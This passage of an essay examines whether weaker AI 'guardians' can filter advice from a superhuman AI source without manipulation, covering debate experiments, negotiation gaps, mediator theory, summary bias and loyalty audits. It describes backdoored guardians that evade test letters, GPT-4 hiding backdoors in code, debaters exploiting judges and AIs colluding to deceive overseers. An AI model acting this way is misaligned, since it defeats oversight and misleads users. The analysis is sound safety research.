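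In medicine, patients' outcomes provide the missing baseline. If the source predicts how many attacks the drug will prevent, the guardian can compare the predictions with what happens, and an honest forecaster's errors should average about zero. Digital suffrage has no such baseline. If digital minds deserve the vote, good arguments should push the doctor steadily in one direction, just as manipulation would.

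Dai's objection centred on an attack that imitates a normal conversation about philosophy or ethics, and may rest on a false claim that neither the reader nor her AI can identify as false. They could identify it only if someone had worked out which kinds of philosophical reasoning reliably lead to the truth, a problem he calls *metaphilosophy*. Until then, nobody can say what the doctor would have concluded from good arguments without the source's influence, so her guardian has nothing to compare her actual conclusion with.

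Christiano conceded part of this. A defender as capable as the attacker can tell which of two messages will persuade more, but it never sees the drafts that the attacker discarded. It therefore can't distinguish a suspiciously persuasive message from one that persuades because its conclusion is right. He thought this could happen only when the right conclusion depends on something that other people know and the user and her AI don't. That may be uncommon among friends who all have good AI advisers, but it is the usual situation for the doctor, who is listening to the source because it knows things that she and her guardian don't.

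A guardian as able as the source could try to recreate the drafts the source discarded. It could write a thousand sincere letters about digital suffrage and predict their average effect on her. A weaker guardian would write weaker letters, so a better argument from the source would look like manipulation because it would affect her more than those letters.

In a separate discussion, another researcher suggested to Dai that the AI needn't prove manipulation. It could tell its user that she might just as easily have received a letter convincing her of the opposite, and ask whether she still wanted to read this one. Dai answered that people fall for bad counterarguments too, so the warning would apply to almost every letter, and reading the AI's counterarguments would be no safer than reading the letter itself. The other researcher accepted that the user has no protection if the letter also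 persuades her AI and the AI knows of no counterarguments.

Dai's answer seems too pessimistic about the warning. The doctor can benefit from it without reading the opposing letter, because she learns from it that feeling convinced is weak evidence on this subject. But the warning would make her doubt honest letters just as much.

Defining manipulation might be easier than solving metaphilosophy. A commenter on *Decoupling deliberation from competition* points out that people could try to identify which kinds of behaviour count as manipulation and agree not to use them. The commenter thinks success might make a full theory of philosophical reasoning unnecessary for this purpose, and estimates that almost nobody is working on such a definition.

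### Weak judges of strong debaters

No experiment has put a guardian between people and a superhuman source. The nearest substitute is *debate*, in which two equally capable AIs argue for different answers and a weaker judge picks one. Each debater is meant to point out flaws in the other's case that the judge would have missed. With debate, the doctor would read the source's letter alongside a critique by an AI of similar ability to the source.

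Early results were encouraging. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two AI debaters read a science-fiction story that the judges could not see and defended different answers to a question about it. Software marked which of their quotations were genuine. AI judges chose the correct answer 76 percent of the time and human judges 88 percent, compared with 48 and 60 percent without help. With a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time, AI judges were right 54 percent of the time and human judges 78 percent.

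More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, whereas more persuasive lone advisers made them less accurate. This supports giving the source an opponent. But the debaters' only advantage was having the text, and the AI judges were otherwise about as capable. The experiment shows that a judge can extract hidden facts from rivals who know them, relying a lot on genuine quotations. It provides little evidence about what happens when an opponent reasons better than the judge.

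Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured ability with ratings like those of chess players. In debates over factual questions, judges improved as their general ability rose, while the debaters' success at misleading them stayed roughly flat. They also had AIs play Mafia, a party game in which five villagers try to work out which player is secretly killing them. General ability improved the villagers' detection more than it improved the killer's deception. Both findings suggest that greater ability does not always favour the deceiver.

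Oversight is less reliable when the AI being overseen is much cleverer. Engels and colleagues calculated how well a trusted AI could oversee a stronger one through a chain of steps, with each AI overseeing a slightly more capable one that then oversees the next. With a total gap of 400 rating points, the whole chain would succeed 51.7 percent of the time in debate and 13.5 percent in Mafia, and less often if the AIs at the top were stronger still. In chess, a player with a 400-point advantage should take about ten of every eleven points. The gap between a guardian and a superhuman source could be far larger, and nobody has tested whether the fitted lines still hold in that range. The debate calculation also assumes that the debaters really oppose each other, but Engels and colleagues acknowledge that advanced AIs might cooperate to deceive the judge.

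Hidden texts also mattered a great deal. When judges can see the same material as the debaters, results have been mixed. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tried to find out why in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong AI solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its solution. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines how well the judge recognised right solutions and wrong ones.

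| Task | Stronger AI | Judge | Problems each solves alone | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% and 59% | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 61% and 29% | +15.7 |

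The changes in the second and third rows are small enough to be chance, and a simpler prompt halved the gain in the first. The size of the gap alone doesn't explain the pattern, since the gap is larger in the second row than in the first. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's points independently. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge began to summarise the critic's opinion as if it were testimony.

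Where the critic helped, it mainly stopped the judge from accepting wrong solutions. One independent critique produced almost all of the benefit, and later rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. So a short critical note from a guardian could help, provided the doctor tests the criticism instead of believing it. But the experiment covers only five pairs, on problems that a computer can mark, and its critics came from the stronger side. A guardian much weaker than the source would resemble the critics that made no difference, unless it was still much better than the doctor.

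### Human judges did better than expected

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose subjects closer to what the doctor faces. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated an unfamiliar development in science or technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, with one defending a true statement and the other a false one. About half of the human judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised the share who chose the true statement from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Questioning a lone adviser left the share about the same, at 51.3 percent before and 48.8 percent after.

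The improvement is real but modest. Random guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time, and two in five judges were still wrong after hearing the truth from a very capable AI. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Confidence after the debate also helped predict accuracy, since people who rated theirs at 85 or more out of 100 were right three times out of four.

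Weaker AI judges, which are closer to a guardian than human judges are, gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, possibly by chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent, a drop that chance almost certainly doesn't explain. These results differ from the human ones partly because the AIs already knew many of the answers, so a debate had more opportunity to mislead them.

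Carro and colleagues also let AI judges discuss a debate before deciding. In panels of three copies of one model, a judge in the minority gave up a correct answer 25.8 percent of the time and corrected a wrong one 17.7 percent of the time. In panels of different models, judges in the minority corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up correct ones, and discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. The doctor would therefore do better with a few different guardians that discuss their judgments than with several copies of the same one, although similar training, which Demski discusses, limits how different they could be.

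These debaters wrote at most 100 words a turn, always faced an equal opponent, and had no practice against the particular judge. A source would have none of these handicaps. Carro and colleagues also describe an experiment in which other researchers trained debaters against a weaker AI judge. This raised accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Hostile text can mislead an AI assistant even without such training.

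### Losing without noticing

If the source wants something in return for its help, the guardian may have to bargain with it, and a weaker guardian may get a worse deal without the guardian or the doctor realising. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested part of this on 69 of the AI company's employees in December 2025. Each received $100 to spend and an AI agent, which interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then negotiated for their owners' belongings, and nobody could intervene.

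Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, its most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Opus or by Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model. One of the all-Opus runs was real, and people handed over the goods from its 186 deals, which were worth just over $4,000.

The stronger agents did better. In the mixed runs, Opus completed about two more deals per person than Haiku. Across all four runs, it got $2.68 more for the same item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median item cost $12. The same broken folding bicycle sold for $65 with Opus as the seller's agent and $38 with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference, so an owner couldn't make up for a weak agent that way. Anthropic notes that these results resemble other researchers' earlier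 findings on model size and negotiation.

The people represented by the weaker agent mostly didn't notice that they had done worse. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both parties, people rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which agent had produced which, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. That split could easily be due to chance, but it could also reflect a real preference for Opus that a sample of 28 was too small to confirm. The survey asked only the agents' owners, so it doesn't show whether the weaker agents recognised that they were losing.

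This was a friendly market among colleagues, and nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. The gap between the two models was tiny compared with the one between a guardian and a superhuman source, but it still cost people money without their noticing. A wider gap would probably cost them more, though at some point the losses might become too large to overlook.

Anthropic could measure the loss because it had run the same market with different agents and compared the prices. The doctor could do this on a small scale by asking two guardians to negotiate the same agreement separately. But if both were much weaker than the source, they might accept similar bad terms, and the comparison would falsely reassure her.

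## How much benefit survives the filter

A guardian that blocked every letter would keep the source from steering the doctor, but her patients would go on having attacks that a cheap drug could prevent. She needs to know how much of the source's knowledge can reach her through an intermediary. Economists have worked out an exact answer for one very simple case. For messier cases, the evidence comes from studies measuring how AI summaries differ from the original scientific papers, and from chess and Go players, who have spent years learning from programs that no human can beat.

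### What a neutral go-between can save

The economic theory starts from *Strategic Information Transmission*, in which Crawford and Sobel (1982) model an adviser who knows something and a listener who has to act on it. In the doctor's case, the unknown might be θ (theta), the share of her patients who should get the new drug. The source knows θ exactly, while she knows only that it lies between 0 and 1 and that every value is equally likely. She chooses a share *y*, and her loss is (*y* − θ)², so missing by 20 percentage points is four times as bad as missing by 10.

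The source wants her to treat more people than she should, perhaps because a popular drug makes digital minds popular. Its own loss is (*y* − θ − *b*)², where *b* is its *bias*. A source with a bias of 0.3 wants her to treat 50 percent of her patients when 20 percent is right. It can send any message without penalty, and she can't check what it tells her.

If she ignores the source, her best choice is to treat half of her patients, and her average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If she lets the source decide, the share of patients treated is always too high by *b*, and her loss is *b*².

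Talking sounds better than either, but the source has a reason to exaggerate. If she took its figures at face value, it would add 30 points to each, and if she learned to subtract 30, it would add 60. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, the source reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. With a bias of 0.1, meaning the source wants 10 points more than the right share, there are two ranges, below 30 percent and above it, and she treats the midpoint of the one it reports, 15 or 65 percent. If the right share is exactly 30 percent, the source wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. It prefers 15 if the right share is lower and 65 if it is higher, so it has no reason to lie about the range. Once the bias reaches 0.25, even two ranges don't work, and a single message conveys nothing.

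A neutral intermediary, which economists call a *mediator*, can improve on this. It hears the source's report in private and recommends a share, which the doctor is free to reject. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues proved in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (2009) that the best mediator reduces the doctor's expected loss to *b*(1 − *b*)/3 for any bias up to 0.5, above which no mediator can help.

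The table shows her average loss under each arrangement. The figures for direct talk use a formula from *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026), which gives the loss with *j* ranges as 1/(12*j*²) + (*j*² − 1)*b*²/3. In the last column, the source may choose any share up to 1 − *b*, a rule that Goltsman and colleagues analyse.

| Source's bias | Ignore the source | One direct message | Best neutral mediator | Source decides | Source decides, up to a cap |
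|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.053 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.070 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

With a bias of 0.3, the mediator removes about a sixth of the loss she would suffer by ignoring the source. Her typical error, the square root of the loss, falls from 29 percentage points to 26, a change hospital staff would hardly notice. With a bias of 0.1, the source is much more useful, but the mediator is barely better than direct talk. Goltsman and colleagues found that two rounds of conversation do as well as the best mediator when the bias is at most 1/8. Longer conversations can also convey something at some biases, up to about 0.35, where a single message can't.

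For any bias below 0.25, the doctor's loss is smaller if she lets the source decide than if she uses the best possible mediator. She does worse by keeping the last word because the source hides what it knows when it expects her to use the information against its wishes. She would do better still by letting the source decide up to the cap, which is 70 percent for a bias of 0.3, but only if somebody makes her accept the source's choice. If the source picks 50 percent, she can infer that 20 percent is right, and if she then treats 20 percent, the source will start to reveal less. The loss in the model also counts only badly chosen treatment. Someone who fears the source's influence would count handing over the decision as a further loss.

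### Why noise can make a biased source more honest

The best guardian achieves its result by sometimes deliberately giving the doctor the wrong recommendation. With a bias of 0.3, one optimal rule has the guardian ask the source for the right share to treat. If the answer is below about 13 percent, the guardian recommends treating 30 percent. If the answer is higher, it usually recommends 57 percent, but roughly one time in seven it recommends 30 percent.

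The doctor knows the rule but not which case she is in. She hears "30 percent" a quarter of the time, and the right share in those cases averages exactly 30 percent, so she has no reason to choose anything else. When she hears "57 percent", the right share averages 57 percent.

Suppose the right share is 5 percent, so the source wants 35. An honest report leads to 30 percent and a false one usually leads to 57. Since 30 is closer to 35, the source tells the truth. Without the noise, the doctor would know that a low report meant a share between 0 and 13 percent, and she would treat about 7 percent. The source would then prefer 57 to 7, so it would never report a low share. The noise makes a low recommendation ambiguous, so she reacts to it less sharply, and the source gets a result closer to what it wants by being honest.

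Blume, Board and Kawamura devised this rule before Goltsman and colleagues proved that no neutral mediator can do better. They described it as a faulty line that occasionally loses a message and delivers a random one instead. Goltsman and colleagues also point out that a mediator who merely relayed or censored messages would be worthless in this model, because the source could do the censoring itself. Designs that mainly block and shorten messages can therefore help only by protecting the doctor from something the model leaves out.

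The theoretical effect has some experimental support. *Bayesian Elicitation* (2019) reports that in an experiment by Blume, Lai and Lim, mediating the talk between senders and receivers led senders to reveal more and raised receivers' payoffs.

If a hospital used this rule, though, many patients would have attacks they could have avoided, because the guardian would still recommend 30 percent about one time in seven when the right share was 90 percent. The doctor would also want to know whether the day's figure was genuine. If the guardian told her, she would again react sharply to genuine low reports, and the source would stop making them. The guardian can therefore serve her only by withholding this from her, which hardly fits the open and loyal assistant that Gwern and Forethought have in mind.

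*Communication via a strategic mediator* (Ivanov 2010) shows that, for any bias in the source, some self-interested mediator gives the listener as high an expected payoff as the best neutral mediator would. The natural candidates are mediators biased in the opposite direction from the source, such as a guardian that is slightly too reluctant to prescribe. *A strategic mediator who is biased into the same direction* finds that a mediator who shares the direction of the source's bias can also help, but only if the source would have conveyed some information by talking to the listener directly. Neither result gives the doctor a way to find a guardian with the right bias, and a guardian with the wrong degree of excess reluctance could leave her worse off than a neutral one would.

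She can also gain by learning how far the source's interests differ from her patients'. Jain and Roy analyse cases in which the conflict depends on a future event that neither side can foresee, and they find that, with the best mediator, publishing everything known about that event helps. Suppose the source's bias will be either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability, depending on the suffrage vote. If nobody can predict the vote, both sides behave as if the bias were 0.3, and her expected loss is 0.070. A reliable public forecast would reduce it to 0.057 on average, because she would learn much more when the forecast bias was 0.1 and only slightly less when it was 0.5.

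### What the theory assumes about the doctor and her guardian

Because this mediator follows a fixed rule, it can do its job even if it is far weaker than the source. No one can promise the same of a guardian that has to recognise manipulation.

The formula is simple only because the doctor in the model is perfectly rational. She knows the source's bias exactly, calculates averages without error, and treats a message only as evidence about θ. Flattery doesn't affect her, and no message can change what she wants. The model therefore measures what she loses because the source hides information out of self-interest, and leaves out undue influence. If a message could make her want to treat more patients regardless of their health, the formula would no longer describe her loss.

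The theory also assumes that nobody can corrupt the mediator. If the source took control of the guardian and the doctor kept following the guardian's recommendations, she would unknowingly be letting the source decide. At a bias of 0.3 her loss would be 0.090, so she would be better off with no guardian and no letters.

In another respect the model is too pessimistic, at least for medicine, because it assumes that she can never check what the source tells her. She can compare its predictions with her patients' results, and a source that expects this has much less reason to exaggerate. The model fits the letter about digital suffrage better, although the letter's subject is much harder to reduce to a single number.

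### What summaries lose

Blocking and noise aside, most intermediaries will spend much of their time shortening what they pass on. Current systems make mistakes even at this, and they tend to err in the same direction.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the originals, mostly abstracts from leading science and medical journals. They looked for summaries that went beyond the original by turning a finding about certain patients into a statement about patients in general, by moving a result from the past tense to the present as though it held for everyone now, or by turning a finding into advice.

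In one trial, weekly dulaglutide at either of two doses improved blood-sugar control over 26 weeks more than a placebo did in young people with type 2 diabetes. The model LLaMA 3.3 70B produced a version that described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for them. This version left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the placebo, and added a general claim of safety.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. When the researchers asked for a summary, the number rose to 31 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 46 with DeepSeek, 65 with ChatGPT-4o and 89 with LLaMA 3.3. When they told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, Claude's count fell to 24, but DeepSeek's rose to 87, ChatGPT-4o's to 80 and LLaMA's to 93. A doctor who tells her guardian to be careful may therefore get worse summaries.

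Peters and Chin-Yee also had three of the systems summarise 100 full medical articles and compared the results with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for physicians. The odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the AI systems as for the experts (95 percent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles on this measure.

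These results should be discounted somewhat. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and developers have replaced them several times since. The Claude models stayed statistically close to the originals when summarizing abstracts, so the task doesn't make the fault inevitable. The method also counts every shift from past to present tense as a distortion, even when the shift is harmless, and doesn't test whether the broader claim was true. Outright errors are a separate problem. Peters and Chin-Yee cite an earlier test of news summaries in which the share of misrepresentations ranged from 15 percent for OpenAI's models to 34 percent for Google's Gemini.

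The one-sidedness matters most for the doctor. If her guardian's errors were random, they would largely cancel out over many letters. But a guardian that keeps dropping qualifiers like "in patients over sixty" and "for six months" will make every drug sound more widely useful than it is. If the source wants its drugs used, the guardian's bias adds to the source's, even if nobody intends it.

Some of the remedies are easy to apply. Lowering a model's temperature, which controls how random its wording is, from 0.7 to zero reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76 percent. The guardian could also fill in a form for every medical claim, copying the patient group, dose, duration and comparison word for word from the letter. A form works for a claim about a drug, but it would help little with the new theory of why the disease flares up, because nobody can say in advance which parts of a new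 theory must be kept.

### Ideas that crossed without words

A summary can only shorten what someone has already put into words, and a superhuman mind may know things that nobody has words for. Chess offers the best evidence that such knowledge can still reach people. DeepMind's program AlphaZero taught itself the game without studying human play. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that many of its internal representations nevertheless correspond closely to familiar human concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts unfamiliar to humans.

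They proceeded in four steps:

1. For a given position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that it considered and rejected. They searched its network for a simple pattern of activity that was stronger along the chosen line, and treated each such pattern as a possible concept.
2. They collected positions that illustrated the concept and used some of them to train an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, which rarely found the right moves in such positions. They then tested it on the rest. This step eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates.
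3. They checked whether AlphaZero's own games accounted for the pattern better than grandmasters' games did, and dropped another 27.1 percent of what remained because it was not new enough.
4. They turned the surviving concepts into puzzles, with AlphaZero's moves as the solutions.

Fewer than two candidates in a hundred survived. Many of the candidates were ideas that the weaker version already had or that applied to only one position, so the low survival rate doesn't mean that 98 percent of AlphaZero's knowledge can't be taught.

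Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title, then tried the puzzles. Each worked through a first set, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. Together they solved 13 of the 52 puzzles in the first sets and 24 of the 51 new ones. One went from 0 out of 12 to 5 out of 12, while another barely improved, from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Their results got better on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

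In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which drew a pawn forward, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king just enough to make a queen sacrifice work a few moves later. Strong players know each of these ideas, but the combination surprised the grandmaster. He called another idea based on the same concept useful but "not natural".

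Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept, which seems right, since it had four participants and no comparison group that studied other puzzles. The grandmasters may have learned to look for strange moves in general rather than learning the particular ideas, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier for some of them. A correct answer also meant only that the player agreed with AlphaZero. Agreement is a good standard in chess, where the program's results prove its strength, but on digital suffrage it would measure only how far the source had persuaded the reader.

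Even so, a guardian could borrow two parts of the method. The researchers extracted the lessons from inside AlphaZero, so the program could not choose them for their effect on the audience. The doctor's source would have to allow this inspection or be unable to prevent it. The researchers also tried each lesson on a weaker machine before showing it to any human. The doctor's guardian could likewise teach a medical theory to a copy of itself, then check whether the theory helps the copy predict new cases and whether the copy's political opinions have shifted.

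Teaching by example avoids rhetoric, but the source still chooses the examples. Someone who learned ethics from a hundred real cases chosen this way would absorb whatever pattern the source had put into the selection, and might find that pattern harder to argue with than a letter.

### Go players and their programs

One small study tested this with chess players, but professional Go players have experienced it in their working lives. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Master beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world, by three games to none. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes Ke as saying that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". A few months later, a successor that had learned only by playing itself beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11.

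Strong programs then became freely available, and human play improved. *Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess players, also summarises research on Go. It reports that Choi and colleagues found the quality of Go players' individual moves was fairly stable until a free program was released in 2017. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at a gain of about two percentage points in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones. The chess study also describes a natural experiment by Shin and colleagues, in which players serving in the Korean army had no access to the program and did not improve significantly, while their civilian peers did. The improvement was therefore probably caused by the program rather than by general excitement about the game.

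Two percentage points per move can add up over a long game, but humans are still far weaker than the programs. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* notes that no human has reached a rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. If the usual rating formula holds across a gap this large, the best human could expect to win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero. Humans have learned something useful from these programs, but only a small part of what the programs can do.

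It is harder to say whether the players understood what they learned. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes how human moves have converged on such programs' choices since 2017, and suggests that players copy the machines' solutions and pass them on to each other. Other work by Shin and colleagues found that players' moves became more novel in the years after the programs appeared, and that more novel moves tended to be better. This may reflect creativity, but a move that is new to the historical record can still be copied from a program. Players probably both copy and create, and a player who copies an opening for long enough may come to see why it works.

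Go players use the programs as tutors and reviewers, which is also relevant to the doctor. A player can go through yesterday's game, try a different move, see how the program responds and try another. A channel limited to one letter a month would have taken away most of this. It could have delivered a list of good openings, but not the hundreds of small experiments through which a player learns why a move is bad.

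Fast exchanges would also give a manipulative source feedback that it wouldn't get through a slowed channel. Go players could safely use them because the programs had no objective outside the game, and the final score revealed bad advice. The doctor could reasonably allow fast exchanges with her source on a narrow subject where answers can be clearly scored, such as reading scans whose diagnosis the hospital already knows, and still refuse to discuss politics with it.

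### Crumbs from the table

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2000) imagined where this might end in *Catching crumbs from the table*, a one-page story in *Nature*. It is written as an editorial in a scientific journal that has received no original research for 25 years. "Metahumans", whose parents chose a gene therapy for them before birth, do all the new science and share it directly from brain to brain. Human journals print translations of this work that puzzle even the most brilliant humans.

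The remaining human scientists have therefore taken up *hermeneutics*, the interpretation of other people's work. Some decipher the translated papers, as Japanese scholars once deciphered Dutch medical books. Experiments have recently confirmed one reading of ten-year-old publications. Others take metahuman devices apart to learn what physical principles they use. A third group observes metahuman laboratories from a distance with a neutrino detector, itself a metahuman device that no human understands.

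The editorial defends this work. Humans in the story neither compete with the metahumans nor face danger from them, so they lose nothing by studying at their own pace. They may also notice uses that metahumans overlook, because metahumans are so far ahead that they tend to be unaware of human concerns. Its example is a treatment that would let an adult's mind grow gradually to the metahuman level, which might never occur to anyone who already had such a mind. Similarly, the doctor's source may know everything about the disease without having asked which side effects her patients would rather live with.

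The life Chiang describes may be less alien than it sounds. 4gravitons' *Science as Hermeneutics* (2020), a blog post about the story, calls his picture "oddly familiar". Most scientists already spend much of their time trying to understand other people's results.

### Benefits of use and benefits of understanding

People in the story enjoy the products of metahuman science without understanding any of it, and nobody denies that they are better off. Real medicine has often worked the same way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieves pain. If trials show that the new drug prevents attacks, the doctor's patients will benefit whether or not she understands the theory behind it.

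This works because she can count the attacks, because a failure would show up within months, and because she gives the drug to people like those in the trials. When one of these conditions fails, she begins to need the theory. For example, a patient may be pregnant or taking another medicine that the trials excluded. If the doctor understands why the drug works, she can make a sensible guess about such a patient; otherwise she has to guess blindly or ask the source again. Damage that takes thirty years to appear is even harder to detect, because without the theory she may not know what to look for.

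The argument about digital suffrage is at the other extreme. Suppose a checkable channel could somehow deliver only the verdict that digital minds deserve the vote. The minds would benefit if enough people acted on it, even without understanding why. But the doctor could not defend her vote to a colleague, apply the reasoning to a new kind of mind, or tell whether the verdict still held after circumstances had changed. Most people would also say that a voter should have reasons of her own, which the verdict alone can't give her.

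Mathematics falls in between. People can use a verified proof at once, even if nobody understands it yet, but many mathematicians care more about the understanding that proofs bring. Collas (2026) argues that the journey towards a shared understanding is the one thing nobody can mass-produce. Harris, in *Knowledge Collapse*, recalls that the mathematician Pierre Deligne chose his career on learning that "one could earn one's living by playing". No channel, however wide, can deliver that benefit, because it consists in doing the mathematics oneself.

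Practical benefits mostly survive a narrow channel. A formula for a drug, a faster algorithm or the design of a safer reactor takes up little space, and people can test each one without trusting the source. Understanding usually takes explanations, examples and many questions, which give the source its best opportunities to influence the person asking. A hospital that accepted only testable products might therefore get most of the medical gains with little risk, but its doctors would learn only slowly why their treatments work.

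## How anyone could know that the intermediary is loyal

If the hospital's doctors want to learn faster, something has to read the source's explanations before they do. A guardian could do this if it is capable enough to notice what is wrong with the explanations. But the doctors can't fully check a mind that capable either. They would have the same trouble checking a second AI assigned to watch the guardian, because it would have to be nearly as clever as the guardian, and adding a third AI wouldn't help.

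Asking a guardian whether it is loyal doesn't help, because a disloyal one would also say yes. Bostrom and Shulman expect humans to find it hard to verify that an AI is trustworthy even when it is, especially if it is capable of sophisticated strategic thinking. They add that experts who had verified it might still struggle to convince everyone else. If Kokotajlo and Demski are right that AIs will build the guardians, an AI may also have designed the tests of their loyalty.

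The regress stops if people reach something they can check for themselves, such as a short program or a forecast that has come true. But these are often better evidence of a guardian's skill than of its loyalty.

### What tests can catch

The hospital could test a guardian with letters in which its experts have planted manipulation. Suppose a disloyal guardian misbehaves only once in 10,000 letters, and the hospital sends it 1,000. The chance of catching it is about 9.5 percent. The hospital would need about 30,000 letters to raise the chance to 95 percent, assuming the guardian is as likely to misbehave on a test letter as on a real one. But the guardian might have a *backdoor*, a hidden disposition to behave differently when it meets a particular signal. If the signal is an odd phrase that only the source uses, ordinary test letters will never reveal the backdoor.

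In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman compared this problem to buying foreign software. If Russia or China buys Windows, its security agencies can't find every flaw in it. If they find one deliberate flaw, they can stop trusting the supplier, but finding none proves little. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that two distrustful parties could inspect all of a model's training data, then retrain it from scratch to confirm that they get the same result. Shulman thought this was too optimistic, because people have slipped vulnerabilities into open-source programs whose code anyone could read. He still favours keeping full records, because a longer record gives a saboteur more chances to make a mistake.

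He also described a way to find out how good the tests are. Researchers train an AI to deceive while obeying rules for good reasoning and honest reporting, and see whether a weaker judge catches it. In early work of this kind by Redwood Research, GPT-4 tried to hide backdoors in computer programs, and the researchers' procedures blocked some of them. The hospital could do something similar by making deliberately disloyal copies of its guardian and auditing them alongside the original.

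Suppose one in five guardians on the market is disloyal. Suppose also that a hospital tests its audit on copies its staff have made disloyal, and that the audit catches 90 percent of these copies while wrongly rejecting 5 percent of loyal guardians. If real disloyalty is as easy to catch as the staff's imitation, a guardian that passes has a 2.6 percent chance of being disloyal. If real disloyalty is much better hidden and the audit catches only 10 percent of it, the chance is 19 percent, barely below the 20 percent before the audit. The hospital has to guess how much real disloyalty the audit catches, because it can measure the catch rate only on the copies.

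Shulman had another idea that could help with selective truth. A newspaper article can mislead people without a false sentence, but researchers can detect this by asking readers factual questions with known answers. The hospital could have volunteers read the guardian's summaries for a month and then quiz them. If they came away with false beliefs that mostly favoured the source, something would be wrong with the guardian, even if every line was true. The quiz wouldn't show whether the cause was disloyalty or the known tendency of AI summaries to overstate medical findings. It also requires questions whose answers people already know.

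### Building one that unequal parties can trust

Bostrom and Shulman consider a similar problem between rival powers, who need some reason to trust a *treaty bot*, an AI that enforces an agreement between them. They could build it together and make it transparent to both, but this fails if either party can't detect a subtle *Trojan horse* (a hidden function) or a weakness that the other has introduced. Alternatively, the less sophisticated party could design the bot, and the more sophisticated one could inspect and accept it. This reduces the risk of a hidden function that only one side can detect, but it fails if the weaker party can't design a capable enough bot.

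If humans built a guardian jointly with a superhuman source, they would fail the first condition from the start. Their engineers could read everything the source contributed and still miss the one harmful part. Humans who designed the guardian alone would avoid that danger but probably fail the second condition, because their guardian might fall far short of parity with the source.

The second procedure suits simpler intermediaries much better. Humans have already written proof checkers, and they could write a program for the economists' neutral mediator, which only has to follow a fixed rule. The source should inspect that mediator, because the rule gives the source a reason to be honest only if the source believes the mediator will follow it. A guardian works for one side and doesn't need the source's approval. Letting the source inspect it would be a mistake, because the source could learn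 the guardian's blind spots.

A guardian is closer to what Bostrom and Shulman call an enforcement bot for internal use. They think an organisation could trust such a bot more easily than rivals could trust a shared one, for example because the organisation has confidence in all the humans who developed it. The doctor could rely on this reason only as long as humans developed the guardian.

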